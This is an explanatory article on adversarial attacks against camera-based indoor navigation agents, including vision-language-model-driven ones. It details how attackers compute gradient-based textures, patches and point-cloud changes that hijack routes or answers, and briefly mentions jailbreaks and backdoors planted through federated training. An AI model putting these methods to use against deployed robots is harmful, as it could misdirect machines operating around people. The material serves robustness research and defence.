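# Adversarial textures and objects against indoor navigation agents

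## Navigation agents, how they are scored, and what an attacker can change

An indoor navigation agent is a program that uses camera images to steer a body, such as a wheeled robot or a cylinder in a simulator, through a building. Researchers call any such program an embodied agent because it acts on data from its own sensors, and its actions determine what the sensors record next. Most of these agents interpret images with deep neural networks, which makes them vulnerable to adversarial examples. Someone who knows how a network responds can create an adversarial example by computing a small change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that causes the network to interpret it incorrectly.

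Early work on adversarial examples mostly concerned single images or static scenes. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) describe *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* as the first study of adversarial attacks on agents that move around. They changed objects instead of images. In one example, the agent has to say which room the chessboard is in, and they alter nearby objects such as the sofa and a laptop.

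A simulated sofa gets its colours from its texture, an image wrapped around its 3D shape. An attacker can repaint the whole texture, attach a patch (a bounded picture, like a sticker), or add a new object to the room instead. The damage depends a good deal on the agent's task.

### Four tasks

In point-goal navigation, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018), a working group's set of recommendations, gives the example of an agent that starts at the origin and must reach the point (100, 300), in metres. The task is trivial in an empty space but hard in an unfamiliar, cluttered building. Many versions supply an idealised position sensor, so the agent needs its camera only to get around walls and furniture.

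Object-goal navigation replaces the coordinates with a category, such as "refrigerator". The agent needs to recognise a refrigerator and predict roughly where people keep one. *Stubborn* (2022), which describes a simple baseline for the task, uses a typical set-up. The agent receives colour and depth images and a position and compass reading, and it has four actions (forward, left, right, stop) and at most 500 steps. Success depends much more on recognition than it does when the goal is given as coordinates, so an obvious attack is to stop the network from recognising a goal object, such as a bed.

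*Embodied Question Answering* (Das, Datta and colleagues, 2017) introduced a task in which the agent starts at a random place in a house and has to answer a question such as "What color is the car?" It has to work out that the car is probably in a garage, find a way there, look, and reply "orange". Each question in the first dataset, EQA-v1, has a single target object and is about which room it is in, what colour it is, or what stands on, above, below or next to something.

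In vision-and-language navigation, the agent follows a route described in words. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the agent must go upstairs, pass a piano, go through an archway, turn right where the hallway ends at some pictures and a table, and wait by the moose antlers on the wall. The paper's Room-to-Room dataset contains 21,567 such instructions, with an average length of 29 words. Because the instruction mentions landmarks along the way, an attacker can target the piano as well as the antlers.

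### One step, and the steps after it

Li and Jiang (2026), in *AdvNav*, write one step of instruction following as

$$a_t = \pi(v_t, \mathcal{H}_t, I).$$

Here $v_t$ is the current view, the image from one position and camera direction, $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the history of earlier views and actions, and $I$ is the instruction. In the other tasks, a coordinate, a category or a question replaces $I$. The policy $\pi$ maps these inputs to an action $a_t$. The body moves, the camera captures the next view, and the cycle repeats until the agent issues a stop action or runs out of steps. One run is an episode, and its sequence of positions is the trajectory.

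In a simulator, software called a renderer draws each view. Liu and colleagues write the view at time $t$ as $\mathbf{I}_t = \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{c}_t)$, where $\mathcal{R}$ is the renderer, $\mathbf{x}$ is a 3D object and $\mathbf{c}_t$ stands for conditions such as camera position and lighting. The agent's actions set the camera part of $\mathbf{c}_t$. An attacker changes $\mathbf{x}$ once, and the change appears in every view that contains the object, at whatever size and angle the agent sees it.

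This is why one wrong action matters so much. An image classifier that misreads one photograph starts afresh with the next, but if an agent turns left at a doorway where it should have turned right, all its later views change and the wrong turn is in its memory. It may see the altered object again from an angle the attacker did not plan for, or never see it again.

The agent may also correct its own errors, which Li and Jiang list among the things that make attacks on navigation hard to optimise. How well it recovers depends partly on its training. Anderson, Wu and colleagues compared an agent that practised only along the correct route with one that followed its own choices and learned from wherever they led. In buildings known from training, the second agent succeeded in 38.6% of episodes, against 27.1% for the first. In new buildings the gap was much smaller, at 21.8% against 19.6%. Because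 an agent can recover, one misread view is weak evidence that an attack succeeded, and an experiment has to run whole episodes to find out.

### What sits inside the policy

The 2017 agents were neural networks trained for the task. Anderson, Wu and colleagues built an agent that used a standard image-recognition network to turn each view into a list of numbers. It kept its memory in a recurrent network, which updates an internal state at every step. Das and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate shortest paths, then refined it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes.

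Li and Jiang describe two later stages. In the first, researchers moved to transformers pretrained on images and text. One of these, HAMT, chooses among the available moves at each step using the instruction, the current image and the history of observations and actions. In the second, more recent stage, a large general-purpose model makes the decision. MapGPT gives such a model the instruction and the visual input and has it reason about where to move, with no training on the navigation task. Li and Jiang tested MapGPT with GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL, both vision-language models, which relate images and text. Question answering has also moved to large models. *Vision to Geometry* (2025) combines a multimodal language model with a 3D memory of the building, so that the agent can handle a series of questions and searches in the same place.

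In *Safety of Embodied Navigation*, a survey of attacks and defences, Wang, Hu and Mu (2025) write that large language models have broad common sense and a better grasp of complex commands, but also bring their own vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safety rules. An attacker designing a texture can inspect every weight of a small open policy, whereas the model behind a newer agent may be accessible only through a company's interface. Results against the older policies may therefore be weak evidence about the newer systems until the attacks are tested on them.

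### Hops and steps

Room-to-Room agents jump between fixed points in the Matterport3D Simulator, which Anderson, Wu and colleagues built for the task. The simulator contains panoramic photographs taken at these points, which are about 2.25 m apart and number 117 per building on average. A graph connects two points if a robot could pass between them. At each step, the agent picks a neighbouring point and the simulator shows the panorama taken there.

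Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, objected that this reduces navigation to a visually guided search of a graph. The agent is given the building's layout, always has its own location, and never bumps into anything. They moved the same instructions into continuous space, where each action moves the agent 0.25 m forward or turns it 15 degrees. A route of four to six hops on the graph became one of about 56 actions. Their best agent reached the goal in roughly a third of episodes in unseen buildings. They could not convert 23% of the routes, which ran through holes in the scans, past doors that someone had closed between photographs, or over points that no robot on the floor could occupy.

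Both formats are still in use. *P3Nav* (2026) defines the task for each. In the continuous version, the agent predicts reachable waypoints so that it can still use graph-style planning.

Agents that move on a graph are much easier to attack than agents that move on a continuous floor. On a graph, the camera can only be at a hundred or so known points, so an attacker can check how an altered object looks from all of them. On a continuous floor, the camera can be anywhere, and small differences in movement give slightly different views each time. The attacker then has to design an alteration that works on average over many positions and lighting conditions, an approach known as expectation over transformation.

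### The buildings

EQA-v1 uses 774 synthetic houses from SUNCG, a collection of houses that people designed with an online interior-design tool. The House3D software turns them into places an agent can move through. *Building Generalizable Agents with a Realistic and Rich 3D Environment* (2018), which introduced House3D, reports 45,622 scenes and about 5.7 million objects, drawn from only 2,644 distinct 3D models, so each model appears over 2,000 times on average. Das and colleagues called House3D a middle ground between simple synthetic worlds and realistic ones, and its images are easy to tell from photographs.

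The scanned collections are photorealistic in that their surface colours come from photographs of real rooms. *Matterport3D* (Chang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) supplied 10,800 panoramas of 90 buildings, with textured 3D meshes of the same interiors. Ramakrishnan, Gokaslan and colleagues (2021) followed with 1,000 buildings from 38 countries in *Habitat-Matterport 3D Dataset (HM3D)*. They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. Compared with real photographs, views rendered from HM3D scored about 20.5, while views from RoboTHOR, a synthetic collection, scored about 160. The scans have faults, mostly holes where the scanner missed a surface, but HM3D has fewer of these than its predecessors.

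Most continuous experiments on the scans run in the simulator Habitat (Savva, Kadian and colleagues, 2019). It loads a building as a mesh and renders thousands of images per second, fast enough to train an agent on tens of millions of steps. In the paper's point-goal experiments, the agent is a cylinder 0.2 m wide and 1.5 m tall that turns in 10-degree steps. It can slide along a wall it hits, and a forward action does not always move it the full 0.25 m. *Vision to Geometry* now uses HM3D scans in Habitat for its questions, and *StopWatch* (2026), on object search, also evaluates on HM3D. The synthetic houses of EQA-v1 are therefore no longer the natural test bed, even for question answering.

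The Room-to-Room panoramas are photographs, so they contain no separate objects whose textures can be repainted. An experimenter has to edit the pictures or work with the mesh. Habitat also offers a depth sensor, which measures distance rather than colour, so a new texture leaves the depth image unchanged. Adding an object or changing its shape alters both the colour and depth images. Depth is an important input, since Savva and colleagues found that only agents with depth generalised well from one scene collection to another.

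### Keeping score

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to the goal. Anderson, Chang and colleagues insisted that an agent must signal its arrival to succeed, because one that wanders past the goal without signalling has not recognised it. An attacker can therefore make an episode fail by causing the agent to stop too early or by keeping it from stopping at all.

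How close an agent must get to its goal to succeed varies a lot. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) allows 0.36 m, *Stubborn* 1 m, and Room-to-Room 3 m. An agent that an attack leaves two metres from its goal would fail under the first two limits but succeed under the third.

Success says nothing about detours. The usual remedy is SPL, success weighted by path length, which Anderson, Chang and colleagues proposed as the main measure. A single episode scores

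$$S\cdot\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)},$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path and $p$ the length of the path the agent took. SPL is the average of these scores over all episodes. If the shortest path is 6 m and the agent travels 10 m and succeeds, the episode scores 6/10, or 0.6. If it fails, the episode scores 0, however near it came.

An average SPL of 0.5 can mean that the agent took perfect routes in half the episodes and failed the rest, or that it succeeded in all of them by routes twice as long as necessary. A fall in SPL under attack is ambiguous in the same way unless the success rate is also reported. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists further problems. SPL ignores turning on the spot, so an attack that makes an agent spin for a hundred steps before it carries on would not lower the score. SPL also penalises the same detour more on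 a short route. One extra metre lowers the score to 0.8 on a 4 m route but only to 0.95 on a 20 m route, so one cannot compare SPL across datasets whose routes differ much in length.

*StopWatch* points out that the shortest path assumes the agent knows where the object is, which an agent that has to search cannot know. It therefore reports a second score that uses an exploring expert's path as the reference. On ordinary SPL, even an undisturbed agent scores well below 1 in object search, so the effect of an attack is best measured by the drop from the agent's own clean score.

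Distance to goal is the distance that remains when the agent stops. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) measures it along the shortest walkable path, as Anderson, Chang and colleagues recommend, because a goal behind a wall can be close in a straight line but far on foot. Li and Jiang use straight-line distance instead. For question answering, Liu and colleagues report answer accuracy and three measures of distance to the target object: the final distance, the change from start to finish, and the smallest distance at any point. The smallest distance helps diagnose failures, because a small minimum with a large final distance means that the agent came close to the object and then moved away.

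An agent following instructions can also reach the right place by the wrong route. *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping* (2019) introduced nDTW, normalised dynamic time warping, to measure how similar two paths are. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives it, for a single episode, as

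$$\mathrm{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\mathrm{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\cdot d_{th}}\right).$$

$R$ is the reference path, with $|R|$ points, $Q$ is the agent's path, and $d_{th}$ is the success threshold. DTW matches the points of the two paths in order so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible, and returns that total. Take a reference of five points and a threshold of 3 m. If the agent follows the first two points exactly and is 3 m off at each of the other three, the total is 9 m and the score is $\exp(-9/15)$, about 0.55. Identical paths score 1. Human raters preferred nDTW to the other measures in the 2019 paper's comparison. An attack that sends the agent on a long loop through the wrong rooms but still lets it arrive would lower nDTW but not the success rate.

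All of these numbers have to be compared with the agent's performance when nothing has been altered. The best agent that Anderson, Wu and colleagues trained for Room-to-Room succeeded in 20.4% of test episodes, while people succeeded in 86.4% and an agent that picked a random direction and kept going succeeded in 13.2%. An attack that lowered the trained agent's success rate by about seven points would therefore reduce it to chance. Li and Jiang avoid part of this problem by counting an attack as successful only if the agent completes the instruction on clean views and fails on the altered ones.

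### Where the attacker stands

An attacker can tamper with the camera stream, the scene in front of the camera, or the agent's training data.

An attacker who controls the camera stream can add noise to the images after the camera has taken them and before the policy processes them. This gives the finest control over what the policy receives, but it normally requires access to the robot's software or video link. However, Wang and colleagues cite work in which attackers disturb a camera from outside with electromagnetic signals.

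An attacker can also act earlier, during training, by controlling some of the data. Wang and colleagues describe federated learning, in which many households train a shared navigation model without pooling their recordings. A malicious household can alter its own data to influence the shared model. It can also plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the agent misbehave when a chosen trigger appears.

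An attacker who changes the scene needs only to get into the building, or get an object into it, because the robot's own camera will capture the change. For example, a visitor could put up a poster and leave. This gives the attacker much cruder control than altering the camera stream, where they could choose the noise for each frame. In the scene, they choose one surface, and distance, angle and lighting determine which pixels reach the policy. The object may also never come into view. Attackers usually also limit how far any colour value may change, called a perturbation budget, so that people in the building do not notice.

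Papers classify these attacks differently. Wang and colleagues divide them into physical attacks, which work through the environment, and model-based attacks, which target the model itself. They count as physical an attack that adds the same noise pattern to every input frame. Li and Jiang group that attack with others on the agent's view, separate from changes to the scene. Their division is more useful here because it reflects what the attacker needs access to.

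Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, which show whether to raise or lower each input value to make an error more likely. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and either tries changes and watches the outputs or computes the attack on a substitute model and hopes it transfers. A black-box attacker may still have extensive access to the model. Li and Jiang, for example, feed altered views to the agent as often as they like and record its probability for every available action, which is more than a bystander could learn by watching a robot in a corridor.

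The survey's table marks most of its texture and patch attacks on navigation agents as white-box. If a robot runs a published model, an attacker can mount such an attack without touching the robot, by downloading a copy of the model, computing a texture against it at home, and bringing only the printed result into the building. Computing the texture requires gradients to run from the agent's output back through the rendered image to the texture. The renderers in most simulators do not pass gradients on, so Liu and colleagues swapped in a differentiable one.

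## How gradients reach an object's texture

To repaint a sofa so that an agent goes wrong, an attacker has to choose colours for many thousands of points on its surface. For each point, they need to know whether more red, green or blue would push the agent towards a mistake, and how strongly. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2024) uses patches of 512 by 512 points, which have 786,432 colour values. Testing each value separately would take that many renderings for one round of changes, which is far too slow. With gradients, an attacker gets this information for every value from one rendering and one backward pass through the computation that produced it.

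### From the agent's output to one texture value

The object $\mathbf{x}$ in $\mathbf{I}_t = \mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{c}_t)$ has a shape and a texture $T$. A texture attack keeps the shape fixed and adjusts $T$. Let $T_j$ be one value in $T$, such as the amount of red at one point.

The attacker also needs a score $J$ that rises as the agent gets closer to the intended failure. Liu and colleagues try to lower the probability that the agent assigns to the correct answer, so their $J$ is the negative of that probability. Chen and colleagues raise the error of the agent's object detector. In *Hijacking Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents with Adversarial Environmental Attacks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) raise the log-probability of a route that the attacker has chosen.

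The chain rule then gives the effect of $T_j$ on the score:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial T_j}=\sum_{t}\sum_{p}\frac{\partial J}{\partial I_{t,p}}\cdot\frac{\partial I_{t,p}}{\partial T_j}.$$

The sum runs over all frames $t$ and pixels $p$. The factor $\partial J/\partial I_{t,p}$ measures how one pixel affects the score. Backpropagation computes it as it does in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the input changes. If the agent has memory, a frame from several steps ago still affects its present decision, so the gradient reaches that frame too.

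The factor $\partial I_{t,p}/\partial T_j$ is how much the pixel changes per unit change in the texture value, and it depends on the renderer. In the simplest case, the renderer blends a few neighbouring texture values and multiplies the result by the brightness of the light on the surface. If a pixel takes a quarter of its colour from $T_j$ and the light factor is 0.8, the derivative is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If the score also rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in that pixel, the pixel contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 to the gradient of $T_j$.

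The derivative of a pixel with respect to a texture value is zero for most pairs of the two, because the pixel shows a different part of the scene. A point on the back of the sofa that doesn't appear in any frame gets no gradient, so the attack leaves it unchanged.

The formula omits one effect of the texture. By changing the agent's action, the texture also changes where the camera goes next. Yang and colleagues avoid differentiating through this movement by fixing the camera positions in advance. In their calculation, the agent follows a known route up to the object and then the attacker's route, whatever it would have chosen itself. Liu and colleagues also compute their textures for given trajectories. The gradient therefore shows how to change the agent's decisions at positions on the planned route, but not at other places where a half-successful attack might leave the agent. Finding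 out what happens there requires a test in which the agent moves freely.

### Mask, step and clip

A scan of a building often stores the colours of all its surfaces in one large image, called a texture atlas. The gradient covers the whole atlas, so an attacker who applied all of it would repaint the walls and floor along with the chosen object. Yang and colleagues prevent this by multiplying the gradient before each update by a mask $D$, which is 1 for the parts of the mesh that belong to the object and 0 elsewhere. Chen and colleagues don't need such a mask for their colours, because their patch has its own small image, which they place on the object by hand.

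With $g$ as the gradient, one round of the attack is

$$T \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\left(T+\alpha\,(D\odot g)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ returns any value that has gone too far to the nearest permitted one. This is projected gradient descent, or strictly speaking ascent here, since the score goes up.

The projection in Yang and colleagues' attack keeps each colour value within 0.3 of its original and within the scale from 0 to 1. A value that starts at 0.5 can end anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. One that starts at 0.85 can rise only to 1, because the scale ends there.

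The attacks differ in how they turn the gradient into a step. Liu and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Yang and colleagues use Adam, which adapts the step size for each value. Chen and colleagues keep only the gradient's sign, so a value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. Values therefore reach the limit of their allowed change quickly, but weak evidence about a colour is treated the same as strong evidence.

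### Why an ordinary renderer gets in the way

Backpropagation requires knowing every operation between the texture and the pixel, but a simulator's renderer usually returns only the finished picture. Liu and colleagues had this problem with the renderer for EQA-v1, which runs on OpenGL, a standard interface to graphics hardware. They did not know the renderer's parameters and could not differentiate through it.

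The main obstacle to computing gradients for colours is usually the software. With the camera, light and shape fixed, the colour of a pixel on a matt surface is roughly a weighted sum of texture values, which is easy to differentiate. Shape is harder because a slight movement of a sofa's edge can switch a nearby pixel from showing the sofa to showing the wall, making its colour jump. A differentiable renderer has to smooth or approximate these jumps to give useful gradients for shape.

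The researchers replaced the original renderer with a neural mesh renderer that Kato, Ushiku and Harada published in 2018. Both draw meshes, but the neural renderer lets gradients pass back to texture and shape. After computing the attack, the researchers saved the altered scene in ordinary 3D files that the original renderer could open, although the attack lost some of its effect in the process.

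Yang and colleagues replaced the photographs in Room-to-Room with images rendered from the Matterport3D meshes using PyTorch3D, a differentiable graphics library. This takes a lot of memory, so they simplified the meshes, lowered the resolution of the textures, and rendered only the parts of each panorama that contained the object. One attack still took about 40 minutes for Room-to-Room on an NVIDIA A40 graphics processor, and 90 minutes for RxR, a dataset with longer routes.

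The rendered scans also look worse than the photographs. With nothing altered, the success rate of HAMT, the transformer agent they attacked, fell from 75.61% on photographs to 69.64% on rendered views. A fair measure of the attack therefore compares altered and unaltered renderings, as they do. Comparing altered renderings with photographs would wrongly attribute to the attack about six percentage points of the drop that are due to the scans.

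Chen and colleagues use Mitsuba 3, a renderer that models the physics of light. It takes the patch image and the lighting as inputs, and the gradient of the detector's error flows back through it to the patch. This should give more realistic shading than a simple mesh renderer, but the agent runs in Habitat, which renders the same patch differently.

Xie, He and colleagues (2025), in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*, represent the object as a cloud of coloured points instead of using a mesh renderer. They reconstruct the points from colour and depth images. One matrix converts each point's position in the building to a position relative to the camera. Dividing by depth and applying a second matrix, which describes the lens, gives the pixel where the point lands. The attack projects the noise on the points in the same way and adds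 it to the image. The gradient for a point's colour is simple to compute because it comes directly from the pixel where the point lands.

One drawback is that the projection doesn't model light. Each point keeps the colour the camera originally recorded, shadows included, from every angle. To test the attack, Xie and colleagues replace the object's original colour and depth data with the altered data and rebuild the agent's map from it. The simulator doesn't render the repainted object under the room's lamps, so their results are further from what a robot's camera would record than results from a re-rendered scene.

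An attacker can also leave most of the picture to the ordinary simulator. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, optimise object textures against vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into motor commands for a robot arm. Their simulator, MuJoCo, draws the full scene, and a differentiable renderer, Nvdiffrast, redraws only the target object. They then combine the two:

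$$\mathbf{O}_t=\mathbf{m}_t\odot\mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{fg}}_t(T)+(1-\mathbf{m}_t)\odot\mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{bg}}_t.$$

The mask $\mathbf{m}_t$ is 1 where the object appears, so those pixels come from the redrawn object $\mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{fg}}_t$ and the rest come from MuJoCo's picture $\mathbf{x}^{\mathrm{bg}}_t$. Gradients reach the texture $T$ only through the redrawn pixels, because the other pixels don't depend on it.

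The two renderers have to use the same object position, camera and lighting, because a mismatch evidently makes the texture much weaker. The arm failed in 88.1% of attacked trials with everything aligned, 65.8% without alignment of position and camera, and 76.8% without alignment of lighting. Combining two renderers took about 7 seconds per step, compared with 25 for drawing everything in Nvdiffrast. On unaltered objects, the combined images raised the failure rate of OpenVLA, one of the robot models, by at most 1.2 percentage points, so the rendering method itself does little to disturb the robot. The experiments used arms handling objects on a table, but the same method should work for a navigation simulator that exposes the camera position, the lights and the object's mask.

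### Averaging over views

The gradient from one frame gives the best texture change for that frame, but that change may be wrong for another. Suppose an agent sees the same texture value in three views, and the gradients of the attacker's score are +0.5, −0.2 and +0.3. Raising the value slightly would increase the score in the first and third views and reduce it in the second. An attacker who had only the second view would lower the value, making the texture less effective in the other two. An attacker who uses all three views gets an average gradient of (0.5 − 0.2 + 0.3)/3 = +0.2 and raises the value.

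With a step size of 0.1, the value rises by 0.02. To a first approximation, this changes the score by +0.010 in the first view, −0.004 in the second and +0.006 in the third. The attack gets slightly worse in the second view but better on average.

Expectation over transformation applies this idea to all the conditions under which the agent might see the object. Liu and colleagues take it from work by Athalye and colleagues on adversarial objects. With $C$ as the range of camera positions and lighting, $\mathbf{x}_T$ as the object with texture $T$, and $T_0$ as its original texture, the attacker solves

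$$\max_T\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{c}\sim C}\left[J\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x}_T,\mathbf{c})\big)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|T-T_0\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

The constraint says that no single texture value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Since nobody can render every possible view, the attacker draws $K$ of them and averages:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_T J\big(\mathcal{R}(\mathbf{x}_T,\mathbf{c}_k)\big).$$

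How useful the average is depends on which views are sampled. Liu and colleagues use five camera positions for each object, spread over a half-circle one metre away. An agent that first sees the sofa from four metres away, or from the other side, is outside that range. Chen and colleagues place cameras in full rings at several distances and keep the views in which the detector finds the object. *Tex3D* also varies the object's pose, the brightness, the contrast and the blur, because its textures must still work when made into real objects. Some attacks instead use a weighted average that gives important views more weight.

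Computing the texture from more views does help. For a television, Chen and colleagues compared a patch texture computed from one view with one computed from 20. The detector missed the television in 74.38% of test views with the one-view texture, 89.26% with the 20-view texture and 19.01% with no patch. They say they tested on 100 views that the optimisation had not used, but the percentages correspond to 90, 108 and 23 views out of 121, which seems inconsistent with a test of 100. The 121 may include the views used to compute the texture, in which case the advantage on new views could be smaller than reported.

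Yang and colleagues give separate evidence from whole routes. They rendered the altered object at one, two or three successive positions while computing the texture, then measured how often the agent ended up at the attacker's destination in new episodes. The rate was 4.08% with one position, 12.25% with two and 19.05% with three. A texture that works only at the first position turns the agent once, but the agent still has the original instruction and can resume following it at the next position.

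The attack averages over instructions and routes as well as camera positions, using batches of 16 episodes that pass the object. Room-to-Room has three instructions for each route. With only one of the three, the agent reached the attacker's destination in 12.93% of new episodes, compared with 19.05% with all three. An attack on an agent that reads instructions and remembers its route therefore has to average over the text and the history as well as the camera and the light.

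### What a budget of 0.3 or 32/255 means

Most of these attacks limit how far the colours may change, but they measure the change in different places.

| Attack | How it renders the altered object | Update | Limit on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Neural mesh renderer | Gradient descent with momentum, up to 60 steps | 32/255 per pixel of the rendered frame |
| Yang and colleagues | PyTorch3D | Adam, 300 steps | 0.3 per texture value |
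| Chen and colleagues | Mitsuba 3 | Signed gradient, 100 steps | No stated colour limit; the attack also adjusts the patch's opacity |
| Xie and colleagues | Point projection | Adam, 200 steps | 32/255 on the object's points |

On a scale from 0 to 1, 32/255 is about 0.125. The renderer comes between the texture and the frame, so comparing the two papers' limits does not establish that Yang and colleagues allow changes more than twice as large as Liu and colleagues do.

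In a dim corner where the light factor is 0.4, a texture change of 0.3 produces a pixel change of only 0.12, just inside the limit of 32/255. In full light, the same texture change produces a pixel change of 0.3, well outside the limit. From across the room, one pixel covers many texture values, and the changes partly cancel if some values have gone up and others down. Converting between a limit on the printed texture and a limit on the camera frame therefore requires knowing the lighting and the viewpoint.

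Liu and colleagues limit the change in the frame because they want to attack both texture and shape. Colours and positions have different units, so one number cannot limit both directly, but changes to either alter the pixel colours. They penalise the difference between the clean and altered frames, averaged over the sampled views. The weakness is that this measure depends on the sample, so an object that stays within the limit in five views at one metre could exceed it under a brighter lamp.

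Xie and colleagues also use a limit of 32/255, but apply it to the points. Since their projection has no lighting, a colour change on a point should appear in the image at about full strength, so their colour limit is probably closer to Liu and colleagues' than to Yang and colleagues'.

A larger colour budget helped only modestly. Yang and colleagues tried limits of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the agent reached the attacker's destination in 16.33%, 19.05% and 22.45% of new episodes. Using three rendered positions instead of one helped much more than multiplying the colour budget by five. Doubling the number of optimisation steps to 600 also helped more, raising the rate from 19.05% to 26.53%. At least for this attack, the main difficulty is finding a pattern that works from several positions and with several instructions, and making the pattern more vivid does little to solve that.

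These numbers don't measure whether a person in the building would notice the change. A change of 0.3 can shift each colour channel by up to 76 of its 255 levels, which is large for a photograph but might go unnoticed on a patterned carpet.

### Why texture and not shape

The same chain rule works for shape if the position of a mesh vertex replaces the texture value. Liu and colleagues tried both under the same frame limit, on questions where the agent starts 30 steps from the target object. The agent's accuracy was 44.19% with nothing altered, 27.14% after changes to shape and 4.26% after changes to texture. They explain the gap by citing earlier findings that convolutional networks, which these agents use, rely heavily on local texture to recognise things.

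People responded in the opposite way. Liu and colleagues altered the texture and, separately, the shape of 30 objects, and ten online workers chose a category for each picture. The workers were right 83.3% of the time for altered textures and 32.7% for altered shapes. An attacker who wants to mislead the agent without confusing people in the house therefore has good reason to prefer texture.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the shape attack. Moving the edge of a dark sofa by one pixel in front of a white wall changes that pixel from dark to white, which is far more than 32/255, so a limit on each pixel should restrict shape more than texture. But workers couldn't recognise two-thirds of the reshaped objects, so the deformations must have been serious, and it is unclear how much the limit held the shape attack back. The 23-point gap is large enough that texture would probably keep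 some advantage under a different limit, at least against agents of that generation.

There are also practical reasons to change an object's texture rather than its shape. Liu and colleagues made texture their default because they thought it would transfer more easily to real rooms. Someone can wrap a printed pattern around a chair, but has to rebuild the chair to change its shape. Chen and colleagues consider even a full new texture too costly because it may require 3D printing, a replacement object or a projector, so they prefer a patch on transparent film. Reshaping furniture can also change where the robot can drive, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent failed because its network misread the object or because the object was in the way.

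Texture attacks cannot mislead an agent that has only a depth sensor. Repainting an object leaves the depth image unchanged, so the derivative of every depth pixel with respect to every texture value is zero, and the attacker has no gradient to follow. Chen and colleagues point out that attacks that place small objects to fool depth-based systems likewise fail on robots that have only a colour camera. An agent with both sensors is still exposed to texture attacks wherever it uses colour to identify objects, even if its depth readings keep it from bumping into them.

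## Attacking the views that matter most in embodied question answering

A plain average over views gives each view equal weight, but some views influence the agent's decision much more than others. An agent that has to say which room a chessboard is in might see a blank wall, a doorway and then a sofa, and the sofa is probably the best clue. Liu and colleagues devised an attack that finds the influential views and concentrates on the objects in them. They call it spatiotemporal because it selects both moments from the agent's history and objects from the room. *Adversarial Attacks for Embodied Agents* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020), a version of the same paper under another title, gives the formulas and describes the experiments in detail.

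### What the agent sees before it answers

The attack on question answering targets PACMAN, the agent that Das and colleagues built for the task. Its navigator has a planner, which chooses to go forward, turn left, turn right or stop, and a controller, which repeats the chosen movement up to five times. The planner is a recurrent network, so it can carry information from the whole route. When the planner chooses to stop, or after 100 actions, a separate module answers the question.

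The answering module uses only the last five frames. It compares each frame with the question, gives more weight to frames that match better, and combines the weighted frames with the question to choose one of 172 answers. *Multi-Target Embodied Question Answering* (2019) points out that if the question is whether a bedroom table has the same colour as a bathroom sink, the agent's final frames show the sink but not the table.

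Each answer is therefore based on a very short history. A forward action moves the agent at most 0.25 m, and a turn rotates it by 9 degrees. Five consecutive frames have four actions between them, so they span at most one metre of movement or 36 degrees of turning, and in most episodes they will show much the same furniture.

### Scoring the views

Let $\mathbf{H}$ be the sequence of past views and $y$ the correct answer. The attacker first measures how strongly each view supports $y$. The agent's image network turns view $t$ into $r$ grids of numbers, called feature maps, each with $u \times v$ entries $Z^{n}_{t,i,j}$. The raw weight of the view is

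$$w_t=\max\left(0,\;\sum_{n=1}^{r}\frac{1}{uv}\sum_{i=1}^{u}\sum_{j=1}^{v}\frac{\partial P(y\mid\mathbf{H})}{\partial Z^{n}_{t,i,j}}\right).$$

The derivative is how much the probability of the correct answer would rise if one entry increased slightly. The formula averages the derivatives over each map, adds up the averages, and replaces a negative total with zero. If a view had two maps, with averages of 0.7 and −0.1, its raw weight would be 0.6. The idea comes from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to show which parts of an image a network's prediction depends on. Liu and colleagues use the idea to compare whole views.

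The next step normalises the weights:

$$\bar{w}_t=\frac{w_t-\mu}{\sigma^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the raw weights, $\sigma^2$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is here a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the five views before an answer have raw weights of 0.02, 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.404 and their variance about 0.105.

| View | Raw weight | Normalised weight | Selected |
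|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | −3.66 | no |
| 2 | 0.10 | −2.90 | no |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.87 | yes |
| 4 | 0.90 | 4.73 | yes |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.04 | yes |

The attacker keeps the $K$ views with the highest weights. With $K=3$, the value in the main experiments, these are views 3, 4 and 5. View 5 is included even though its raw weight is just below the mean, which makes its normalised weight slightly negative.

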